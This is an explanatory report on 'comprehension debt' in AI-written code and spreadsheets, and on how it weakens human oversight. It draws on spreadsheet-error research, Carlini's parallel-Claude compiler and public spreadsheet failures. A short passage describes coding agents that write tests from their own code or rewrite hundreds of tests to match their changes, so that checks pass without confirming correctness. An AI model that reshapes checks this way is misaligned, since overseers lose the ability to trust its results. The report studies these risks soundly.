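# Spreadsheets, scripts and codebases built by AI that no human fully understands

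## AI-built artifacts, debt and human oversight: the basic ideas

AI systems now write a large share of the world's new software. A person describes what they need in ordinary language, and a model produces a formula, a script (a short program for one job) or a whole application. Much of this output is used once and discarded. The rest stays in use, sometimes for years: a budget spreadsheet that a finance team opens every month, a script that copies customer records each night, or a codebase (the full source code behind a product). In this report, an *artifact* is any output that stays in use. An artifact is *illegible* when no available person can explain it well enough to predict what it will do or to change it safely.

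People have long relied on software that no one understands, usually because the person who understood it retired or changed jobs. With AI-built artifacts, there may never have been such a person, and AI can produce them faster than anyone reads them. The question is whether this lack of understanding accumulates as a kind of debt, and whether that debt reduces people's control over systems they rely on.

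### A compiler in two weeks

Early in 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, left 16 copies of the company's model Claude to write a C compiler. A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run, and much of the Linux operating system is written in C. According to Carlini's account, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the job took two weeks, nearly 2,000 working sessions and just under $20,000. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build a working Linux for three families of processor.

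Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, found 3,957 changes from Claude in the project's public record, which had added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. That total can exceed the 100,000 lines in the finished project because it includes lines that the agents later replaced. They think it unlikely that people thoroughly reviewed all of it. A simple calculation supports this, since someone who read 300 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 42 working days for the finished code alone.

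Claude was working here as a *coding agent*, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. Each agent claimed a task, worked on its own copy of the code, combined its changes with those of the other agents, sent the result to the shared version and started again. A *commit* is a recorded change that a programmer can go back to later, like a saved version of a document with a note attached. *Merging* a change means accepting it into the shared version.

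Most teams review a change before merging it. The author opens a *pull request*, which is a proposal to merge, and a colleague does a *code review*, reading the change, commenting on it and approving or refusing it. Carlini's agents merged their own work, so the checking was left to *automated tests*, which are small programs that run the software on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. For example, a test might give the compiler a program that should print the number 4 and check that it prints 4. A computer can run thousands of these tests without anyone reading the code. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem.

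Pull requests can also come very fast. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the engineer behind Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying he shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, with Claude writing all the code. Over an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests leave less than 18 minutes each for deciding what to build and reading the result.

### How much code AI writes

The highest figures come from Anthropic. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code it merged before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic's amended stock market filing puts Claude's share of code contributions above 90% for September 2026, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google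 gave its share as 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving what the AI wrote.

Figures from outside the AI companies are less certain. EconoTimes also reports a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a later survey by the toolmaker JetBrains put AI's share of new code at 47%. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, so somewhere near half is only a reasonable guess.

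These percentages depend on what is counted. When Anthropic's chief executive defended an earlier claim of 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged code closer to 50%. The share came near 90% only when the count included all useful code, even single-use scripts. The count of merged code is better for discussing debt, because nobody has to maintain a single-use script after it has run.

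The volume of code may matter more than the share written by AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the filing gives a multiple of more than 45, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) mistakenly presents the second figure as a 45-fold gain in productivity. Anthropic had warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. But quantity is what matters to someone reading the code, since a useless line takes as long to read as a useful one.

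GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, shows the same growth. According to Anthropic, it had roughly one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

### From technical debt to comprehension debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham brought the word *debt* into software in 1992, in a report on a program for managing investment portfolios. He compared shipping a rough first version to taking out a loan. The team gets the software sooner, but its flaws slow down each later change, and that extra work is the interest. Rewriting the code repays the loan. A small loan can be worthwhile if the team repays it soon. The danger is leaving it unpaid, because the interest keeps adding up. *Technical debt* now means flaws in the artifact itself that make later changes harder. Many of them are *code smells*, patterns that work but make code harder to read or change.

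Seven years earlier, in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had taken a view that is hard to reconcile with this. He argued that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the source code and manuals are secondary. According to Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, such a theory covers what the program does, how it carries out its makers' intentions, and how people can change it over time. The theory is often split among many people, with no one holding all of it.

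One of Naur's examples is also a compiler. A second group took it over to extend it, with the full source code, the documentation and advice from the group that had built it. These weren't enough to keep the second group from proposing several changes that would have wrecked the design. The original group spotted these at once and offered simple alternatives that fitted the existing structure.

Code that no person wrote raises a problem for Naur's view, because it is unclear whose head the theory is in. The software trainer Jason Gorman popularised the term *comprehension debt* in 2025 for the extra time people will need to understand generated code when they have to change it. In *Comprehension Debt*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) defines it as a growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human genuinely understands.

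Osmani's definition is a little too broad for questions of control, because it counts every unread line, including lines that nobody will ever need to understand. Even before AI, no single person understood the whole of a large system, and large systems mostly worked well enough. Comprehension debt is better defined as the gap between what people understand of an artifact and what they need to understand to maintain and oversee it. This definition makes the debt harder to measure, since people often discover what they needed to know only after something breaks.

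Some authors use *cognitive debt* to mean much the same thing. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses the term for a team's loss of shared understanding, and distinguishes it from technical debt and intent debt. Technical debt consists of problems in the code that make a system harder to change. Cognitive debt affects people, who can no longer predict what a change will do. Intent debt is the absence of any record of the system's goals, limits and reasons, which leaves both people and AI agents unsure what the system is for. The three debts worsen one another. For example, a team that doesn't understand its code makes poor changes, which make the code even harder to understand. Intent debt may be the hardest to fix, because a team can tidy code years later but may never recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

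Storey came to this partly through teaching. Student teams in an entrepreneurship course were building software products quickly, and by week eight one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something elsewhere. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is a teacher's diagnosis of one team, with no comparison group that wrote its code by hand, and student projects were failing well before AI. In Storey's account, people who write code themselves, even bad code, build at least a partial understanding of it as they go, whereas people who accept generated code can skip that step. Experimenters have begun to measure this effect. AI could therefore lower technical debt while raising the other two kinds.

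### Clean code with a high debt

Carlini's compiler is fairly clean. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, called it "a competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Yet Carlini specified only some aspects of the design and left the rest to the agents, so no person started with a theory of the whole. Towards the end, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to repair several of the remaining faults but did not fully succeed.

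A compiler is a mild case, though. Lattner could make sense of this one because compilers follow well-known designs, so an expert already knows most of the theory. In a harder, hypothetical case, an agent writes an ordinary program that calculates refunds for a shop's customers. With tidy names, short functions and 200 passing tests, the program has almost no technical debt, but its comprehension debt is high. One function ignores any order older than 90 days, and the code doesn't show whether the legal department asked for that limit or the agent chose a plausible number because the request didn't give one. If a regulator then orders refunds for a year-old fault, whoever has to change the limit can't tell what else depends on it.

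If the agent derived the 200 tests from its own code, they show that the program ignores old orders, but not whether it should. Osmani points out that nobody can write a test for behaviour they haven't thought to specify. When an agent changes a program and then updates hundreds of tests to match, the tests all pass, but someone still has to judge whether the tests should have changed.

Osmani concludes that comprehension debt is more insidious than technical debt, which developers at least notice because it makes their work slow and painful. That seems a bit strong, since Storey lists several symptoms that a watchful team could notice: developers grow reluctant to touch the code, changes have surprising results, and newcomers take unusually long to become productive. But a manager has to look for these signs, and the usual measures of output will look excellent in the meantime.

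### What oversight requires

*Human oversight* means people's practical ability to check what a system does, correct it, and stop or replace it. Authority alone is not enough, since a manager may have the right to switch off the refund program but not dare to because nobody knows which other systems read its output.

These abilities require different amounts of understanding, as Claude's compiler shows. Carlini checked it without reading its code, by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A test program compiled most of Linux with GCC and the remaining files with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system failed, Claude's compiler had miscompiled at least one of its files, and further runs narrowed down which. Replacing the compiler would be even easier, since GCC is free and works better, but correcting it was hard. Most artifacts, such as a shop's refund rules, are harder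 to check or replace because they have no trusted second version to compare with or fall back on.

### The chain from unread code to weaker oversight

The worry about AI-built artifacts rests on four claims, each of which builds on the one before:

1. AI produces more than people read.
2. Because people don't read it, they don't come to understand it.
3. The gap in understanding persists while the artifact stays in use.
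4. People therefore become less able to check, correct, and stop or replace the system.

Each of these claims sounds plausible, which can make the conclusion seem more likely than it is. If each of the four has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

Human readers might keep up with AI-written code, if only because firms slow down to let them. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that reviews took longer and drew more comments after coding agents arrived. These delays are partly evidence against the idea that faster code production leads to unread code, because a review queue forms only where people still insist on reading code before they merge it. The debt grows when people tire of waiting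 and merge code they haven't read.

People might also come to understand the code in other ways, such as by questioning the agent about its work or explaining the code to one another. They can also read code and still not understand it, and Osmani thinks engineers already approve code they don't fully understand. Understanding seems least likely among *end-user programmers*, who build formulas, scripts or apps for their own work and are not professional developers, because many of them could not review the code if they tried.

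The gap in understanding might close with time, if somebody studies the artifact or the organisation throws it away. Storey suggests that a team could relearn a feature by having an agent rebuild it, now that code is easy to produce. Evidence on whether the gap persists is mostly indirect. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the flaws they traced to AI commits were still present in the latest version, but a surviving flaw is not the same as a gap in understanding. Other researchers track *churn*, which is code rewritten or deleted soon after it was added, or, for spreadsheets, the *cell error rate*, the share of formula cells that are wrong. The most relevant quantity would be the *understood share*, the fraction of a codebase that at least one available person understands. Osmani complains that organisations' usual metrics don't capture it.

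Informed people disagree most about the last claim, that oversight suffers. Storey records the view that this kind of understanding is often unnecessary, since managers have always had to trust people whose work they could not follow in detail. This view has some merit, but a manager can normally ask an engineer for an explanation, and someone in the organization understands the work. By definition, no one understands an illegible artifact, so the manager has to rely on testing it from outside or on what another AI system reports about it.

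## What spreadsheet research found about errors before AI

Organisations relied on spreadsheets and programs that few people checked long before AI could write them. Spreadsheets are the best studied. End-user programmers such as accountants and office managers build most of them, and researchers have been counting the errors in them since the 1980s. At least one person understood each hand-built spreadsheet when it was new, which is not true of much AI-written code. The research therefore shows how many errors survive even when the builder knows the spreadsheet and can answer questions about it.

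### How many cells are wrong

Some cells in a spreadsheet hold typed numbers, and others hold formulas that calculate further numbers from them. If one formula is wrong, every cell that depends on it will probably be wrong too, so researchers usually count only the cell where the mistake began.

The best-known figures come from Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, found an average cell error rate of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. In a typical task, participants read a paragraph about a company that sells microwave slow cookers and forecast its income for two years. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could find every error.

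People are no more careless with spreadsheets than with software. In four large collections of industry data, covering about 10,000 code inspections, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines of code contained an error. According to Aurigemma and Panko's *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), software companies typically spend 30% to 40% of their effort on testing and inspection, which reduces the rate to 0.1% or 0.2% by the time the product ships. Spreadsheets, by contrast, go into use with almost as many errors as they had when they were first built.

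Some tasks produce far more errors than average. *Kale* (2026) presents a spreadsheet system designed to prevent certain mistakes. In its experiment, people using an ordinary spreadsheet made the relevant error in 30% to 83% of cases across four known risks. The paper cites these figures alongside Panko's 3.9%, but they aren't comparable, because Panko's figure is the share of all cells that are wrong, not the share of people who made a particular error.

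Panko's headline figure for spreadsheets in real use comes from intensive inspections, lasting several days each, that found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets. The figure is less reliable than it looks because it counts issues with some drafts as errors in finished spreadsheets. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, point out that 30 of the spreadsheets were early versions of financial models. The auditors had raised "issues" to discuss with the builders, who then revised each model six times on average before it was complete.

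But leaving out those 30 only lowers the share from 94% to 91%. Most of the remaining spreadsheets came from two accounting firms that counted only fairly serious errors. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000), one firm counted only spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, and the other counted only "major errors". Selection is probably the larger problem, because companies don't pay for a week of expert inspection on a random spreadsheet, and the ones they choose are likely to be large and complicated.

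Quicker or narrower audits found errors in a much smaller share of spreadsheets. In one, a single auditor spent about two hours on each of 20 spreadsheets and found errors in five. The British tax authority found errors in 10.7% of 273 spreadsheets from small businesses, but it counted only errors that meant the business owed more tax. In 2000, Panko pooled seven audits, including the tax authority's, and found that only 24% of 367 spreadsheets had errors. Panko argues that the older audits missed most of the errors. This is convincing for the two-hour audit, but the tax authority's figure is low mainly because it left out errors that didn't increase the tax owed. Powell and colleagues concluded that the literature could not support any reliable estimate.

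*Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009) reports that an audit of 50 working spreadsheets covered 270,722 formulas and found problems in 1.79% of them. Only 0.87% of the formulas gave a wrong result. The other problems were poor practice, such as typing a number directly into a formula, where a later user may not notice that it needs updating. Panko objects that the auditors spent just 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, compared with about a week for the inspections that found cell error rates of 1.2% to 2.5%. The auditors also had no access to the builders, so they sometimes let a suspicious formula pass because they couldn't be sure it was wrong.

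So 0.87% is probably too low. The laboratory figure of 3.9% may be too high, since most participants in such experiments were students working on an unfamiliar problem, and people correct some errors in a company spreadsheet as they use it. The true rate for working spreadsheets is likely between the two.

### From one wrong cell to a wrong total

Even a low rate can make a wrong final result likely, because the result may depend on many cells. Suppose that a total depends on *n* cells, that each has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one cell doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Each cell is right with probability 1 − *e*. The chance that all of them are right is 1 − *e* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance that at least one is wrong, which makes the total wrong, is therefore:

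1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

| Cell error rate | Total depends on 25 cells | Total depends on 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87% | 20% | 58% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

The error rate is disputed, but even the lowest estimate means that a total depending on 100 cells is more likely than not to be wrong. Keeping that chance down to 5% would require an error rate of about one cell in 2,000, which professional software doesn't achieve even after extensive testing. And 100 cells is not many. The 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas released during court proceedings over the collapse of the energy company Enron contained more than 20 million formula cells, an average of about 2,200 each.

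The formula leaves out several things, mainly copying, and most of them make it too pessimistic. Someone who needs a profit figure for each month will usually write one formula and copy it across twelve columns, so all twelve cells are right or wrong together. In the audit of 50 spreadsheets, each error affected about ten cells on average. Bradley and McDaid therefore count only unique formulas. If 100 cells contain ten different formulas, each copied ten times, and 3.9% of unique formulas are wrong, the chance of a wrong total falls from 98% to 33%. Panko's calculation still holds if all 100 cells contain original formulas, as they could in a large company spreadsheet.

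Errors also cluster in certain spreadsheets. One audit of three workbooks at a single firm found cell error rates of 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. When a few spreadsheets contain most of the errors, more of the others are error-free than the formula predicts. Laboratory results are consistent with this. In the experiments that Panko listed in 2000, most of the spreadsheets had 25 to 50 cells, and 51% of all the spreadsheets had errors. At a cell error rate of 3.9%, the formula predicts errors in 63% to 86% of spreadsheets that size. Some of the gap has other causes, because a few of the experiments used groups, who made fewer mistakes, and some of the cells would have held plain numbers.

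Finally, the formula doesn't account for the size of an error, so a total that is wrong by one cent counts the same as one that is wrong by $100 million.

### Why checking misses so much

Checking a spreadsheet catches only some of its errors. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people looking for errors found about 60% of them. Single inspectors do worse with software, finding 20% to 40% of errors according to Panko's 2016 paper, although Panko's 2010 paper with Aurigemma gave 40% to 60%.

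Adding inspectors helps less than one might hope. In one of Panko's experiments, people working alone found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. If each person's misses had been independent of the others', three people would have found 95%. The teams presumably fell short because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people to find them. They had used spreadsheets for nearly seven years on average. They found 37% of the errors, and nobody found all 15. More than half noticed a formula that covered the wrong range of cells, but only 15% noticed a number stored as text, and 6% noticed a mistake in a formula that looks up a value in a table.

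Seeing a spreadsheet's formulas may not help people find errors much. In an experiment by Dennis Galletta and colleagues, some participants could see the formulas and others saw only the numbers they produced. Both groups found about half of the errors. This suggests that access to an artifact's inner workings is not enough for oversight, because a person also has to know what the formulas should be.

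That knowledge matters most for errors of omission. Panko divides errors into mechanical errors, such as typing a wrong number or clicking the wrong cell; logic errors, where the formula is wrong; and omissions, where the builder leaves out something the spreadsheet needs. In one experiment, participants had to calculate the cost of building a wall with a crew of two people who worked three eight-hour days. Many forgot to multiply by the number of people, days or hours, and omissions made up 53% of all errors. In an experiment with a different task, omissions made up 31%.

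Omissions are hard to find because there may be no faulty cell to look at, so the inspector has to go back to the original problem to notice what is missing. But in Anderson's experiment, 58% of people noticed a formula that left out one variable, the best result for any of the planted errors. The hardest omission to find is probably a factor that appears nowhere in the spreadsheet because the builder never thought of it.

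Testing a spreadsheet by checking its outputs is also difficult, because somebody has to know the right answer. Aurigemma and Panko note that for a complex spreadsheet, the only way to get that answer may be to build a second spreadsheet. Errors are also easy to miss, because a faulty spreadsheet usually displays a number that looks like any other, where a faulty program would often crash.

Software that searches for suspicious cells has done poorly on real mistakes. In Anderson's experiment, such tools caught 27% of the planted errors on average. Aurigemma and Panko then tried Excel's built-in error checker and a commercial product on 44 student spreadsheets containing 97 natural errors, which the builders had made by accident. They judged both tools almost useless. The contrast suggests that people who plant errors tend to choose kinds that are easy to define, and therefore easy for software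 to spot. These were 2010 tools, so the result doesn't show what a current AI model would find.

### Why builders stay confident

Few people test their spreadsheets thoroughly despite error rates like these, and overconfidence seems to be a large part of the reason. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, had 35 students build the slow-cooker forecast alone and then estimate the chance that they had made an error. Their average estimate was 18%, but 86% of them had made one. Groups of three were better calibrated, mainly because they made fewer mistakes. They put their chance of error at 13%, and 27% of the groups had made one. When Panko later showed one class these results, well over half of the students who had worked alone raised a hand to say they thought they were among the few who had got it right.

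Experienced people show the same pattern as students. In a 1987 study by Polly Brown and John Gould, nine highly experienced spreadsheet builders each made three spreadsheets. Errors turned up in 63% of the spreadsheets, and all nine builders made at least one error. On average, they had described themselves as "quite confident" that their work was accurate.

Panko's explanation is that people learn to judge their own accuracy only when they get regular, detailed feedback on it. Expert bridge players judge theirs well because they see the result of every hand and study it. Blackjack dealers don't need to analyse the hands they deal, and they judge their accuracy at blackjack no better than anyone else does. Spreadsheet builders are more like the dealers, since they learn nothing from errors that nobody discovers. Catching some errors may even make their judgement worse by convincing them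 that they are good at finding errors.

In *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts, and all but one had come across spreadsheet errors. The interviewees' most common safeguard, which 96% used, was a "sniff test", a quick look at the final figures to see whether they seemed reasonable.

Only 13% used test cases. One analyst found an error worth several million dollars by luck, on the night of the presentation to the board. A formula pointed to a blank cell, which removed a significant part of the analysis, and many people had checked the result without noticing.

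At least eight of the interviewees described important spreadsheets that got less review than usual because the work was confidential or urgent, or because a senior executive had done it alone. Some analysts said they were certain a spreadsheet was free of errors because they had used it successfully many times. That is weak evidence, because a spreadsheet can be wrong without showing any sign of it.

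### How much the errors matter

Many spreadsheet errors do little harm, which partly explains why organisations that rely on spreadsheets don't fail more often, even though errors are so common and checking is so poor. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, discussed every suspicious cell with the builder, and measured how much the results changed when they corrected each error.

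They raised 381 issues, of which the builders confirmed 117 as errors. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no confirmed errors, and only 11 had an error that changed a number. Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on any number, and most of the others changed a result by less than 10%. But four changed a result by more than 100%, and the largest error came to over $110 million. Powell and colleagues concluded that "devastating errors are rare", but described this as a hypothesis for further research. Spreadsheets in general may be worse than this sample, because the builders were volunteers asked to choose a recent spreadsheet that they understood well.

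In many of the harmless errors, a formula referred to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. The result is correct only until somebody changes one of the two values.

The drop from 381 issues to 117 errors also shows how much the auditors relied on the builders. The two trained auditors had to talk to the builders to learn that about 70% of the issues were poor practice or no problem at all. When the auditors pointed out a wrong formula, most builders saw the mistake at once and seldom needed help to fix it. If no human had understood the spreadsheets, the auditors would have had nobody to ask which of the 381 issues were errors.

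Quality varied widely between organisations. All five spreadsheets from one small consulting company were free of errors. Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, calculated that if a quarter of company spreadsheets are error-free, the chance of a firm getting five out of five is about one in a thousand. This somewhat overstates how unlikely the result was, because Croll singled out the firm after seeing the results. With five firms in the study, the chance that at least one would do this well is about one in 200. The result is still good evidence that careful work can keep errors out, though it doesn't identify what the firm did differently.

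People did not take the most care with the spreadsheets that most needed it. One of the best spreadsheets in the audit scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where someone would almost certainly have noticed a mistake. At a major financial firm, the spreadsheets that calculated tax liabilities in the billions were extremely complex and prone to error.

The other protection is human judgement. Of the 44 people whose views Caulkins and colleagues could classify, 25 saw spreadsheet errors as a significant threat to decisions, while ten used spreadsheets for decisions but weren't particularly worried. Several interviewees stressed that spreadsheets only inform the decisions people make, so an experienced manager can notice when a figure makes no sense. This is a reasonable defence when a manager thinks about the decision, but it doesn't apply to a spreadsheet whose output takes effect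 automatically, such as one that generates a company's bills.

### Thirty years of public failures

*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) examines cases where these protections failed. Thorne and Collins took a list of disasters that the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group maintains, added recent cases, and sorted 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 into twelve categories. ChatGPT suggested the first groupings, and they then checked each case by hand.

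The collection shows how serious spreadsheet failures happen, but it can't show how often spreadsheets fail, because it contains only failures that became public and that somebody traced to a spreadsheet. Panko estimated in 2000 that people were creating hundreds of millions of spreadsheets every year, and nobody knows how many errors in them were caught early or never noticed.

Ordinary slips (wrong formulas, mistyped data and mistakes in moving data) account for 71 of the 121 cases. In 1995 an accountant at the investment company Fidelity left out a minus sign and recorded a $1.3 billion loss as a gain, so one of its funds had to withdraw a promised dividend. Nearly three decades later, Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost about $92 million because of one wrong date.

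Two of the most famous cases were formula errors. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply once a country's public debt passes 90% of its GDP, and governments cited the finding to justify austerity. Other researchers later obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula for an average left out five countries. They also disputed other parts of the method. The second case was JPMorgan's London Whale affair of 2012, named after a trader at the bank. A spreadsheet model of the risk in the bank's trades divided by the sum of some numbers instead of their average. With two numbers, that mistake halves the answer, and here it made the trades look safer than they were. The bank's own inquiry found that staff had approved the model under pressure and ran it by copying and pasting data by hand.

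Thorne and Collins argue that the harm depends less on the type of error than on what people use the spreadsheet for. An arithmetic error of £5.2 million contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, an already fragile British drinks company. After a similar kind of error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, officials discovered about $330,000 in unexpected revenue.

In some of the worst cases, every number was correct and the senders had no reason to suspect the part of the file they could see, but the file also contained data they had not noticed. Spreadsheets can contain hidden rows and sheets, and they can keep a copy of the source data behind a summary table. In 2023 the police service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet that included a tab listing the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and staff. A year earlier, hidden rows in a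 Ministry of Defence spreadsheet had exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants, and the British government set up a secret resettlement programme for those in danger.

Eight of the twelve hidden-data cases date from 2020 or later, which Thorne and Collins describe as the clearest rise in the collection. The trend is less certain because four of the eight came from their systematic search for recent cases, and there was no equivalent search for earlier years.

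The failures most relevant to debt are those that went undetected for years. An error in a design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years, and by then the hospital was finished. Officials judged its ventilation unsafe and spent £16 million on repairs. In South Africa, a fixed number in an actuary's spreadsheet reportedly caused a pension fund to overpay departing members for several years.

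Such errors spread when people reuse spreadsheets. Almost half of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed had encountered errors inherited from an earlier spreadsheet, and one large charity had relied for years on a faulty worksheet that affected contracts worth about $10 million. People also don't reliably find errors by using a spreadsheet. In an experiment described in a review by Powell and colleagues, 70 people changed some of the inputs in spreadsheets they had built earlier. Only 13 corrected any errors, and participants introduced new ones.

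A fault can also become so widespread that working around it is easier than removing it. Excel automatically turned the names of some human genes, such as SEPT1, into dates, and a 2016 study found the resulting errors throughout the scientific literature. In 2020 the body that names human genes renamed some of them to avoid the problem.

Handing over a spreadsheet adds another risk, because the workaround for an error may exist only in someone's memory. The 2026 Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, was about 37 metres shorter than its advertised 2,400 metres. Experienced staff had known that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction, but they had left and the spreadsheet stayed in use. The organisers had lost the understanding of the program that Naur calls its theory. Thorne and Collins warn that this understanding may be missing from the start when AI makes the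 spreadsheet.

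## Spreadsheets and scripts that AI builds for people who do not program

Most people who write formulas and scripts do so as part of another job. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) cites a projection that in 2012 over 55 million workers in the United States would use spreadsheets or databases at work, while fewer than 3 million would be professional programmers. Not all spreadsheet and database users write formulas, but even a fifth of the 55 million would be 11 million people. AI agents now let these people build far larger spreadsheets and scripts than they could build alone.

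### Tools for an immediate goal

In their review, Ko and colleagues distinguish end-user programmers from professionals more by their goal than by their skill. A professional's job is to deliver and maintain software, whereas an accountant who writes a formula wants to finish the accounts. The accountant therefore seldom writes down what the spreadsheet should do, puts too much trust in a few quick tests, and fixes faults as they turn up.

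This is often a sensible use of time. Someone who builds a tool for themselves knows what it should do and may notice when a result looks wrong. In one study the review describes, teams of scientists thought testing their software mattered little compared with the other risks in their field. Problems start when other people rely on the tool, because the builder never recorded what it was for.

Much of this code stays in use for years, though people often think of it as disposable. Users of CoScripter, a tool for automating tasks on websites, regularly copied one another's scripts as starting points for new ones, even when the people who wrote them had never intended them to be reused.

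### How long spreadsheets last

The most detailed figures on inherited spreadsheets come from Robeco, a Dutch asset management company. For *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams*, Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2010) interviewed 27 of its analysts, who spent an average of three hours a day in Excel. On average, a spreadsheet lasted more than five years and was used by 13 analysts. Of those interviewed, 85% said they often passed spreadsheets to colleagues, and 70% had difficulty understanding the ones they received. Most often they wanted to know how the worksheets (tabs) were related, or which cells a formula referred to. Excel's tracing tool was little help, because it works one cell at a time and can't show links between worksheets.

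Other surveys give much shorter lifetimes. In *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry* (2019), which covers two offices at a university, only 16% of staff said the spreadsheets they created typically lasted more than two years.

Both results can be right, because a spreadsheet that lasts five years is far more likely to be in use at any given time than one that lasts a month. Suppose an office creates ten spreadsheets a month, of which nine last a month and one lasts five years. After five years, the office has nine short-lived spreadsheets and 60 long-lived ones in use. The long-lived ones make up 87% of the spreadsheets in use, though only 10% of those created. A debt can therefore build up even if people discard nearly everything they make.

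A long-lived spreadsheet is in use for longer than it took to build. *Spreadsheet Hell* (2008) lists four business projects that took between three months and a year to develop and had been in use for between 14 months and nine years. In every case, development took less than a quarter as long as the spreadsheet had been in use, though these are practitioners' own examples and may not be typical.

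Before AI, lasting spreadsheets tended to come from experienced people. In *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (2008), 47.4% of the more experienced group created spreadsheets that often became "permanent assets" for their organisation, compared with 2.3% of the less experienced group. AI could weaken this link, since a beginner can now ask for the kind of spreadsheet that only an expert could have built before.

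### What changes when an agent does the building

End-user programmers' skill used to limit what they could build. Ko and colleagues describe people who could picture a simple web application but couldn't imagine how to make it work. Unless they found code to reuse, it could be easier to do the job by hand or not do it at all. The limit was never strict, and one estimate from 1999 was that typical corporate spreadsheets doubled in size every three years. But a person who wrote every formula in a spreadsheet had at least thought about each one.

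An agent removes most of this limit. For *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) watched 24 people use a Microsoft research version of Excel's AI agent in February 2026. All 24 used spreadsheets regularly and knew how formulas work. Most tasks took around ten minutes. When the agent started building without first agreeing on a plan, the median personal budget had 10.5 tables. Six participants said they could not have created their spreadsheet without AI, although the tasks were ordinary ones, such as planning a weekly schedule or choosing a film.

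The agent also makes many small decisions that its user never considers. For example, a user who typed the formula for a total would have to choose which rows it covers, but one who sees only the finished sheet may not realise there was a choice.

### One request from start to finish

Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, gives a small example from a commercial tool. A worksheet lists 909 furniture sales in rows 2 to 910, with columns for the product, date, unit price, quantity and total price. The user asks, in ordinary English, for a formula that lists every product with total sales of more than ten units. The tool passes the request to a language model, along with either the whole table or a compact description of it. The description might state that column E contains amounts of money and that each one is column C multiplied by column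 D. The model returns a formula equivalent to this one:

`=FILTER(UNIQUE(A2:A910), BYROW(UNIQUE(A2:A910), LAMBDA(p, SUMIFS(D2:D910, A2:A910, p) > 10)))`

The formula lists the products, adds up the quantity sold of each, and keeps those whose total is above ten. It is correct for the current table, but it stops at row 910, so it will leave out a new sale added in row 911. Few people who needed to ask for this formula could read it well enough to notice.

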